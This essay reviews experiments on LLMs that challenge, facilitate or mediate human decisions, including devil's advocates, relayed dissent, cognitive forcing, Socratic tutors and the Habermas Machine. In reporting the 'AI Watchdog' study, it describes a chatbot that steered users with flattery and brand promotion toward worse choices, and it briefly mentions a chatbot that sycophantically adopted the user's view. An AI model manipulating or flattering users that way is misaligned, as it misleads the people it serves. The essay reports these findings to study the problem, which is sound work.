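*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu et al., 2024) reported the first experiment with an LLM as devil's advocate. Groups of three read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw one from RiskComp, an AI model separate from the devil's advocate. The group discussed the case by text chat, members made their final predictions, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

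The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, so that it would be unreliable for them. On the cases in the experiment, it was right 37.5 per cent of the time for these defendants and 62.5 per cent for the rest. Each group judged eight cases, two of them involving these defendants, so RiskComp's average accuracy was about 56 per cent. Groups therefore had good reason to question it, but an advocate that always argued against its predictions would have been wrong more often than right.

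Some groups had no advocate. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either gave three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. When it joined in, it first classified each new message as analysis, a question or neither. If the message was analysis supporting the side it had to oppose, it replied with one or two sentences challenging the reasoning.

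The final analysis covered 350 people in 120 groups. Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that opposed RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong decisions is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight. With four comparisons against the same control group, one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. The improvement also came mainly from cases like those RiskComp had been trained on. There was no reliable improvement for the kinds of defendants missing from its training data, where groups most needed to doubt it.

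Neither version that opposed the majority had a significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that being challenged lowered members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. When the advocate took part throughout, groups discussed less if it opposed the majority than if it opposed RiskComp. People may find it easier to criticise a software prediction than one they and a colleague have just made. The model was also much weaker than current ones, and some groups stopped answering it because it repeated itself.

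Members of the groups that became more accurate rated their own performance lowest of all five conditions. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful than members of groups without an advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). A company that chose its meeting software by asking employees how well their meetings went might therefore reject the version that made groups more accurate.

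### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

Chiang and colleagues' participants all had the same status, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave theirs different ranks in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Groups had 20 minutes of text chat to choose a new team leader and another 20 to choose a contractor. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to make bold, visible decisions, so seniors mostly preferred the safe option and juniors the risky one. Juniors also believed that the seniors could award them a bonus, though everyone received the same pay.

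Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that raised counterarguments, and half had an AI that also passed on the junior's private objections.

The first system, built on GPT-4o, posted a message after every eight turns of conversation. One component summarised the majority's opinion. A second drafted a message that acknowledged this opinion and then gently questioned it, for example by asking about a risk nobody had mentioned. A third compared the draft with earlier messages to avoid repetition.

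The second system worked in the same way, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rewrote and posted as its own. Only the junior knew it could do this. The system continued to produce its own counterarguments so that the seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior. An anonymous suggestion box would have shown that somebody disagreed, and with only one junior among three seniors, the seniors could easily have guessed who.

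The table gives juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales and the average amount they wrote. Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

| Juniors' averages | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
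| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when the AI raised its own counterarguments, but they did not feel safer. One said that when the AI disagreed, they were no longer the only one who stood out. This resembles the relief Asch's subjects felt when they had a partner. Another found the atmosphere more fluid and reconsidered the seniors' point of view. Seniors' ratings hardly changed in either condition.

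The system that relayed messages was meant to make juniors safer but had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that it increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to the statistical model, the increase was 130 characters for juniors and about 100 for seniors. Seniors had no private channel, so most of the juniors' increase may have had another cause.

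About 80 per cent of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference, which makes the juniors' greater satisfaction with the counterarguments less clearly a good sign. A group could use an AI critic to make its least powerful member feel better about a decision that the critic had no chance of changing. The options also had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether any group judged better.

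### Why relayed dissent failed the juniors

Seniors often ignored the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior little harm in groups where the AI only made its own counterarguments. But when the AI relayed the junior's objection, the junior watched three seniors dismiss it and could not defend it without giving up anonymity.

Nemeth's research suggests a further reason. Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy*, a post about her work, stresses that dissent helps when someone actually holds the view and presents it with conviction. The junior could have been such a dissenter, but the relay made the objection look like one more message from a machine that always objected. It protected the junior by hiding the personal conviction that might have made the others listen.

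The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the public discussion, write private messages and wait up to eight turns for the AI to post. Some found the AI's wording too formal, and one wondered who would be responsible if it changed the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people edit the text and choose when to send it. They also suggest requiring every member to reply to a counterargument before the group decides, which would make the AI harder to ignore. They have not tested whether such replies would be thoughtful or just a formality.

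The assigned roles limit how far these results apply to real workplaces. The juniors were defending a preference that the instructions had given them, and the seniors had only mild power over them, since their seniority was pretend and lasted a few minutes. Someone who might lose a job for objecting could value anonymity much more than these juniors did. But real seniors might be even more willing to ignore a machine. Only 12 juniors tried each system. The experiment also did not include a second human junior, so it did not test how an AI ally compares with a colleague who agrees.

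### Getting people to share what they know

A facilitator can ask quiet members to speak and keep track of what they contribute without taking a side. Researchers test this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows some facts the others don't and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them. Groups usually do badly because they keep discussing the facts everyone already knows.

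Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 281 groups of five in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 when each advantage counted as plus one and each drawback as minus one. But the researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member.

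Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, and some had a human facilitator with no special training. The rest had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds but had no access to the facts about the cities. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that 68 per cent of its messages addressed a particular member, often one who had said little, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages.

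| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human facilitator | LLM facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The extra information did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, members had mentioned enough facts to show that Eldoron was better, but only 23 per cent of the groups chose it. This gap suggests that members gave more weight to facts about the city they already liked. An extra point in Myloria's favour was associated with about half the odds of choosing Eldoron, while an extra point in Eldoron's favour was associated with odds only about 50 per cent higher.

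*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) also found that an LLM can draw out private information. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when an LLM facilitated the whole group. When the LLM instead worked with members individually, the average was 1.9, not significantly higher than without a facilitator.

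Real disagreement seems to help groups weigh information as well as share it. In Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate, and groups that began with differing preferences did better. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, everyone initially favoured the same city, and the facilitator's instructions did not include questioning that preference. An AI that first collected the facts and then asked why the group still preferred Myloria might do better, but Alsobay and colleagues did not test this.

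### Arguing with a chatbot before the meeting

People can also use an AI to prepare for a discussion and then speak for themselves. For a junior employee, this would avoid the main problem with the relay, because the objection would come from a person who could defend it.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Participants first exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them or gave an argument for each side. They then discussed the same question with a person who was secretly a research assistant following a script. The assistant always disagreed at first, then gradually worked towards a consensus.

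After talking to the chatbot, 59 per cent of participants it had opposed changed their answer, including some who became unsure, compared with 31 per cent for the balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for the supportive one. The opposing chatbot's difference from the balanced one was significant, but its difference from the supportive one narrowly missed significance. Many participants praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, but it received the lowest trust rating, 4.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.49 for the balanced one.

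The researchers interpret these changes as greater openness. The changes could equally mean that a single fluent source persuaded people, since the question has no agreed answer that would show whether they changed their minds for good reasons. The chatbot's position also depended entirely on the user's. One participant considered it unreliable because it switched to the user's opinion when questioned, and anyone who adopted its view would have found it arguing for the view they had just given up.

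The chatbots may also have affected how people talked to the research assistant. Participants expressed agreement in 49 per cent of exchanges after the supportive chatbot, 39 per cent after the balanced one and 31 per cent after the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11 to 14 per cent. The statistical test treated the 502 exchanges as independent, but each person contributed about six, so the difference is less certain than the test result implies.

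If the difference is real, its value is unclear. Participants who had just heard that they were right conceded more often to an assistant arguing against them, at least in their wording. That could make a meeting friendlier, but it could also make a junior colleague less likely to press a good objection. The pair had to agree in the end, so the study could not show who would have held out.

### When common ground helps a minority and when it silences one

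Some AI systems are designed to help groups agree. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and others at Google DeepMind built. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their tests of it with 5,734 participants.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM then drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election. The members vote on the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members vote again.

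Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred AI-written statements to those written by human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people simply shared their opinions. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' did, and the minority's about equally well.

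*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. The procedure has advantages for someone like the junior member described by Lee and colleagues. Everyone writes an opinion, so nobody has to interrupt a senior, and the system counts each person's predicted ranking equally.

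How much protection a minority gets depends partly on the rule for choosing a group statement. Suppose four members of a group would rate a statement of their own view at 10 and a compromise at 7, while the fifth would rate them at 0 and 6. In a ranked vote, the majority's statement would win by four to one. If the system instead chose the statement whose lowest rating was highest, the compromise would win. Tessler and colleagues write that rules that weigh everyone equally and rules that consider only the most dissatisfied person were both explored in an earlier version of the machine. The designer therefore has to decide how much a minority counts before the participants write anything.

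Even a fair rule may have the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Reaching agreement quickly may make this worse. Schick's *Why ChatGPT Always Agrees With Us (And Why It Matters)* reports a 2025 study by Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles in which LLMs often brought people with conflicting ideas to agreement faster than they would have reached it without AI.

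Seeking common ground seems most useful when people disagree about values but have to decide together, and when the minority can see its objection in the result. It is riskier when the minority knows something the others don't. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, every member started out preferring Myloria, so a system that predicted approval from those preferences would have recommended the wrong city with everyone's support. The rounds of criticism could correct this only if members mentioned their private facts and the others gave those facts proper weight.

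Minority views can also be missing from the result because the people who hold them don't take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. A statement that pleases everyone who took part may therefore leave out the views of the people most likely to object.

One safeguard would be to publish the minority's objections in its own words beside the common statement, as courts publish dissenting opinions. This matters most when a compromise would hide a factual mistake. In the bookkeeper's meeting, a mediator looking for wording all four people could accept might propose "about 200 euros". The bookkeeper could honestly agree to that, but the lender would still be 5 euros short.

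## Questions, challenges and delays that make users think first

Most people ask an AI for help alone, with no colleague to object to its answer. Designers have tried to make up for this by changing what the AI shows and when. It may hold back its answer, ask a question instead, criticise its own work or argue against the user. Designers hope this will get people to do the thinking they tend to skip once they see a finished answer, such as forming their own view or looking for a flaw.

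Suppose the bookkeeper works out the interest on the loan and asks an assistant to check the figure. The table gives three possible replies. In the middle column, the bookkeeper's figure is 200 euros and the assistant has read the contract correctly. In the last column, the bookkeeper's figure is 205 euros and the assistant has missed the clause on compounding.

| Reply | Assistant right, bookkeeper wrong | Assistant wrong, bookkeeper right |
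|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "The interest is 205 euros." | "The interest is 200 euros." |
| Question | "What sum does the 5 per cent apply to in the second year?" | The same question |
| Counterargument | "The contract adds the first year's 100 euros to the loan, so the second year earns 105." | "The 5 per cent applies to the 2,000 euros lent, so each year earns 100." |

The direct answer is the quickest to use, but also the quickest to copy when it is wrong. The counterargument gives the bookkeeper a reason to check the contract, but if it is fluent it may persuade even when it is mistaken. The question is the same in both cases, so it doesn't pass on the assistant's error. But it also doesn't give the correct figure, so it helps only a bookkeeper who then opens the contract and understands it.

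### Waiting, or answering first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing because they make people think as they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on a quarter of the questions.

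Some participants saw the suggestion and the reasons immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, to give their own answer first and then revise it if they wished, or to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The last row is estimated from the first two rows and the share of suggestions that were wrong.

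| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think first helped them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. They still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Their overall score hardly changed, apparently because they also rejected some good suggestions.

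On these figures, forcing raises scores by about 19 points where the AI is wrong and lowers them by about 5 where it is right, so it would raise the overall score only if the AI was wrong on more than about a fifth of the questions. That threshold is rough, since the loss is small and people might treat a better AI differently. But it suggests that forcing everyone to think about every answer makes more sense the less accurate the AI is.

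The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether the delay or answering first mattered more. Answering first resembles the written commitment that sharply reduced conformity among Deutsch and Gerard's students, but it seems to have protected people less here. If those who answered first had about the same 27 per cent as the others, many of them probably gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. This may be because few people know the carbohydrate content of everything on a plate, whereas Deutsch and Gerard's students could see which line was right.

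In some later experiments, cognitive forcing has not helped. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of a biased AI. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the effect of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

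Leaving out the recommendation may work better than slowing people down before they read it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. But people who ignored the flags would have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would make good use of flags from an AI with more information than they had.

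### Making people respond to a warning

Participants in the food experiment made one decision at a time. In a conversation, useful and bad advice arrive together, and a system that interrupted every reply would soon become tiresome. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a separate program, shown as an animated dog, that monitors a chat and warns the user when it detects manipulation, such as flattery or the promotion of a brand.

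In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a particular choice, such as an overpriced hotel with a lower rating. People followed 71.7 per cent of these recommendations without warnings and 53.7 per cent when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. A third group, who also had to write a response to the warning, followed 63.0 per cent. That figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the writing, but it gives no reason to require a written response.

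People rarely recognised the chatbot's manipulation, even when the warnings changed their choices. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4 per cent of the time, although they followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with them. The experiment counted only recommendations that people had reason to reject, so the warnings may only have made people distrust the chatbot in general.

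Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. *Who Does What* (2026) mentions evidence that doctors suffer from "alert fatigue", and that forcing people to think first can make them rely even more on automated advice.

### When an explanation is worth checking

In most experiments, explanations have not helped people catch an AI's mistakes, even though a bad reason is a sign of a bad answer. People often assume an AI is competent because it gives an explanation, and do not examine what the explanation says.

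*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people don't check an AI's explanations because checking isn't worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as long as doing the task. For example, an explanation is little help in answering a question about a passage if checking it takes as much reading as the passage itself.

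Their reasoning can be put in a simple form. Let v be the value of a correct answer, e the chance that the AI is wrong, k the effort of checking its explanation and s the effort of solving the problem alone. Suppose that checking and solving both always lead to the right answer. Copying the AI then costs e × v on average, and a person who weighs up the options will check only if

k < s and k < e × v.

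For example, suppose a correct answer is worth an hour of the user's time and the AI is wrong one time in ten, so copying its answer loses the user 6 minutes on average. Checking the AI's explanation takes 5 minutes. If solving the problem also takes 5 minutes, the explanation makes no difference, because the user could just as well solve it. If solving takes 20 minutes, a user without an explanation will copy the answer and a user with one will check it. But if checking takes 15 minutes, the user will copy the answer anyway, even though checking is still quicker than solving.

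Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to rely on the AI's wrong answers in harder mazes, but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced this overreliance more. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced it, which fits Shaw and Nave's finding on payment and feedback. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

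*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from two experiments on partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none. But according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution worked even better. The length of a complete path is easy to add up, so withholding part of the path may only make the suggestion harder to check.

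A maze contains everything needed to check a route, but many questions that people ask chatbots don't include the information needed to check the answer, and the AI's explanation may be as unreliable as the answer. Someone who has not seen a film cannot check an AI's description of the team's uniform by reading a longer description. A link to a picture would make checking easier, just as a pointer to the clause on compounding would help the bookkeeper.

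The formula implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI systems become more accurate. If the AI is wrong only one time in fifty, copying its answer loses the user in the example 1.2 minutes on average, so even a 2-minute check takes more time than it saves. People may also underestimate how often the AI is wrong, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done, and so skip checks that were worth making.

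### Questions in place of answers

Socratic tutoring leads people to a conclusion through questions. In 2023, Danry and colleagues compared AI explanations with questions that made the same point. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people judged more accurately whether an argument was logical when the AI asked a question than when it explained the flaw or gave no feedback. This is the best evidence for asking questions instead of giving explanations, but it covers single arguments, not longer conversations.

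Danry has since helped to build a writing tool on this principle, described in *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026). The user writes an essay without interruption. A language model then picks out the claims and the reasons for them, and assesses whether each reason supports its claim. Where the model finds a weak link, a chatbot asks about it without revealing the flaw, for instance by asking how the reason supports the claim. The tool adds a reminder to the text only after the user has put the problem into words.

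Hugenroth and colleagues tried this in a pilot with seven people. Four used the chatbot, and three saw the errors marked directly in the text. One chatbot user said that the tool "let me think for myself". Another complained that the chatbot had asked about something the next sentence answered, but found that arguing with it helped to develop the point. The pilot was too small to show whether questions improve an essay, and nobody assessed the essays.

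Such a tool can also ask misguided questions. The model correctly judged whether one sentence followed from another in 87 of 100 test pairs. At that rate, it would misjudge two or three links in an essay with 20. Because the chatbot asks only about links the model considers faulty, regular users may learn to read every question as "this is wrong". The question then works like a direct answer, and users may rewrite a sound argument in response. The neutral question about the bookkeeper's loan avoids this only if the assistant asks it whether or not it agrees with the figure.

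*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that combines questions with open disagreement. The tutor divides the user's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects the two. If the user offers no evidence, the tutor asks for some. If the user offers evidence but doesn't connect it to the claim, the tutor asks for the connection. For example, when a user argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals, it asks why a friend's behaviour should count against the candidate. It gives a counterargument only when the user's argument is complete but still faulty.

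The tutor is a response to an ordinary model's poor performance in the role. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o play both teacher and student, the teacher merely repeated the student's words at some point in 60 per cent of the conversations, and never openly challenged the student in 53 per cent of them. The new tutor avoided such failings more often than ordinary models did, both with simulated students and in the ratings of 20 people who tried it. These results measure how the tutor behaved, not whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies.

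They also count it as a failure when the tutor changes its position. That is reasonable here because the researchers already knew that the arguments, taken from American presidential debates, were flawed. Outside such a test, a tutor that never concedes would be a poor model of independent judgement, because the student will sometimes be right.

### Short critiques attached to AI output

Some tools give the user an answer or a plan along with a short criticism of it, such as a risk it overlooks or an alternative it leaves out. Researchers, including a group at Microsoft, call these critiques provocations. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey by Microsoft researchers in which many office workers reported doing less critical thinking when they relied on AI for writing. It also cites experiments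 in which provocations made people examine AI output more closely, for example when drawing up a shortlist.

von Davier and colleagues argue that a useful critique has to draw on knowledge of the subject, and that simply asking "Why?" will achieve less. They base this on two tools of their own. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether the user's interpretation would change if the work dated from a time of revolution. Privy helps software developers to find privacy risks in a planned product, and presents possible remedies as questions about the design. Both tools require users to write down some thoughts of their own before they get more help.

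Thirteen people tried ArtBot, and 12 practitioners tried each of two versions of Privy, one with AI features and one without. Many stopped to think when the tools questioned them, and some said the questions raised points they had not considered. Others were mildly frustrated because they had expected an answer. These are observations from small groups, and no one used a version with general questions for comparison. Von Davier and colleagues say such a version would have worked less well, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

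### Arguing against the user

A chatbot that openly argues against the user challenges their view more strongly than one that asks questions. It also supplies opposing reasons, which may help people who could not have thought of them. *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults*, a bachelor's thesis by Ekşi (2026), compared an AI partner that gave the strongest case against the user's view with one that asked Socratic questions and one that provided balanced information. The topic was whether personal lifestyle changes are a meaningful part of dealing with climate change.

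The 159 "participants" were not people but personas played by a small language model, which also played their partners, so the results describe how that model behaves. The personas who faced the strongest opposing case became less favourable to lifestyle changes on average, while the other two groups became more favourable. Ekşi interprets this as resistance to an adversarial AI, but the partner argued against whatever each persona believed. A persona that started out in favour and became less so had moved towards its partner's position, so the average shift does not show whether the personas resisted or were persuaded. Ekşi intends the design to be repeated with people, which would be worth doing.

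*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* provides better evidence, from 45 design students who drafted a new version of a website where residents report potholes and similar problems to the city. After a first draft, a third of the students only reflected on their work. Another third read prompts about how different groups might object. The rest received eight objections from an AI agent in two rounds, written from the point of view of people such as city staff or older residents. All the students then revised their drafts.

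| Average per student | Reflection | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective" (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "Changed my design thinking" (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The agent clearly led to more editing than reflection alone. One student had planned a chatbot that would answer every question online. When the agent objected that some older residents do not use computers or smartphones, the student changed the plan so that the chatbot passed requests on to the city's call centre. But students given written prompts made nearly as many edits and reported exactly as much reconsideration, and the differences in editing between these two groups were not significant. A page of good instructions might therefore provide much of the benefit without any AI. The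 agent's advantage may be that its objections are specific. One student with the written prompts added nothing, and said it would take a day or two to work out what the tensions were.

Nobody judged whether the revised designs were better. Students could also limit the agent's effect by marking ideas that they did not want criticised, and 11 of the 15 did so, sometimes to protect a plan to use a chatbot or other AI. This option probably made the criticism easier to accept, but it let students exempt the decisions they were most attached to.

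In creative writing, the evidence for a dissenting partner is weaker. Bouter and Saunders (2025), in *When AI Says No*, asked 22 people to write three endings to a story, gave them feedback from either a critical or an approving AI, and asked for three more. Three experts ranked the 66 final endings by creativity. On average, they ranked those written with the critical AI higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.111). The test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a higher p-value. Participants found the critical AI somewhat harder to use.

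### How much challenge people will put up with

Criticism can provoke reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed. *Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured this with 158 people. Participants imagined they were about to break a resolution, such as by eating a burger and fries after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then told them directly what to do, politely suggested an alternative, or let its disapproval slip and corrected itself. Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7.

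| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

The polite chatbot annoyed people less and persuaded them more, though some found it boring. Ratings for attention and thought, including whether the message made people "stop and think", did not differ significantly. A polite tone may therefore make people more likely to accept advice without making them consider it more carefully, which is a mixed result for a designer who wants to encourage independent judgement.

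Even the direct chatbot caused only mild anger, well below the middle of the scale. But the scenarios were imaginary, and in each one the chatbot supported what the person had already decided to do. People may react more strongly when an AI attacks an opinion they actually hold. They may also tolerate harsh criticism if it is useful. The agent that criticised the design students was deliberately adversarial in tone, and they rated the experience 5.13 out of 7 for enjoyment. One student said they had ignored the tone and focused on the information. Another felt discouraged because the agent had criticised every aspect of the design.

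The evidence that people dislike the designs that help them is less clear than is often claimed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less than an immediate suggestion. People who liked or trusted a design less did better on the questions the AI got wrong. This could mean that hard thinking is unpleasant, or that noticing the AI's mistakes made people like it less.

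### Who benefits

Forcing users to think first may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who do not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in earlier work, people with a high need for cognition gained more from such forcing, and from explanations given without a recommendation.

Much of this rests on Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where the difference between people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) and the rest depended on how the answers were scored. A fully correct answer named both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent in the first group, but only from 3 to 6 per cent in the second, a change small enough to be due to chance. If we count only the choice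 of ingredient, the first group rose from 8 to 29 per cent and the second from 9 to 26. Both groups seem to have thought harder, but the people who enjoy thinking may have been better at the more difficult step of choosing a replacement.

Some experts who used ArtBot or Privy found the tools' questions condescending or redundant, particularly when the questions challenged something they understood well. Some novices treated the same tools as authorities and risked giving their suggestions too much weight. Users who distrusted AI put off consulting it for as long as they could, so their first ideas were their own, but they missed prompts about risks they had overlooked. Von Davier and colleagues propose adapting the challenge to the user, but an assistant would then have to work out who is an expert, and it could easily mistake confidence for knowledge.

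### Whether the skill lasts without the AI

All these designs might help people while they use them without having any lasting effect. To show that an AI had taught someone to think more critically, researchers would have to test the person later, on new problems, without the AI. None of the experiments described here on forcing, Socratic tools, provocations or counterarguments did this.

The closest evidence is discouraging, though it concerns an AI that persuades rather than one that asks questions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged the truth of news items over four weeks and discussed some of them with an AI. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with its help. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy in judging new items on their own right after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because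 they missed more fake items.

People also judged items alone before talking to the AI, and the researchers found no significant change on that test. It is the better measure of lasting skill, so the results suggest that four weeks of help taught people little and that they were less careful just after each session. The results do not show that people permanently lost an ability.

People may retain more when they use AI actively. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research in which people who wrote essays unaided before getting access to AI had better recall and wrote better essays with it than people who had relied on AI from the start. Those who had relied on AI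 from the start still showed signs of reduced brain engagement after they no longer had it. Both findings favour making an effort first, but remembering facts or an essay doesn't necessarily mean someone can judge a new argument.

Human teachers have also struggled to produce a lasting habit of checking. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes in written cases. But Sherbino found that teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than such training does. If the same holds for AI, users might need a prompt every time and would have to rely on the system to provide it.

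## The risks of an AI that steers people towards dissent

An AI that encourages dissent could make users rely on its prompts to question their beliefs, which would give whoever designs the prompts some control over what they question. It could also talk users out of true beliefs, and people could use it to spread distrust.

### Whether encouraging dissent is still steering

Suppose an AI tells the bookkeeper that independent thinkers question their colleagues' figures, and the bookkeeper rejects the colleagues' figure of 200 euros without opening the contract. The bookkeeper is right only by luck, having followed the AI instead of the colleagues. If the colleagues had given the correct figure of 205 euros, the same message would have led the bookkeeper to reject it.

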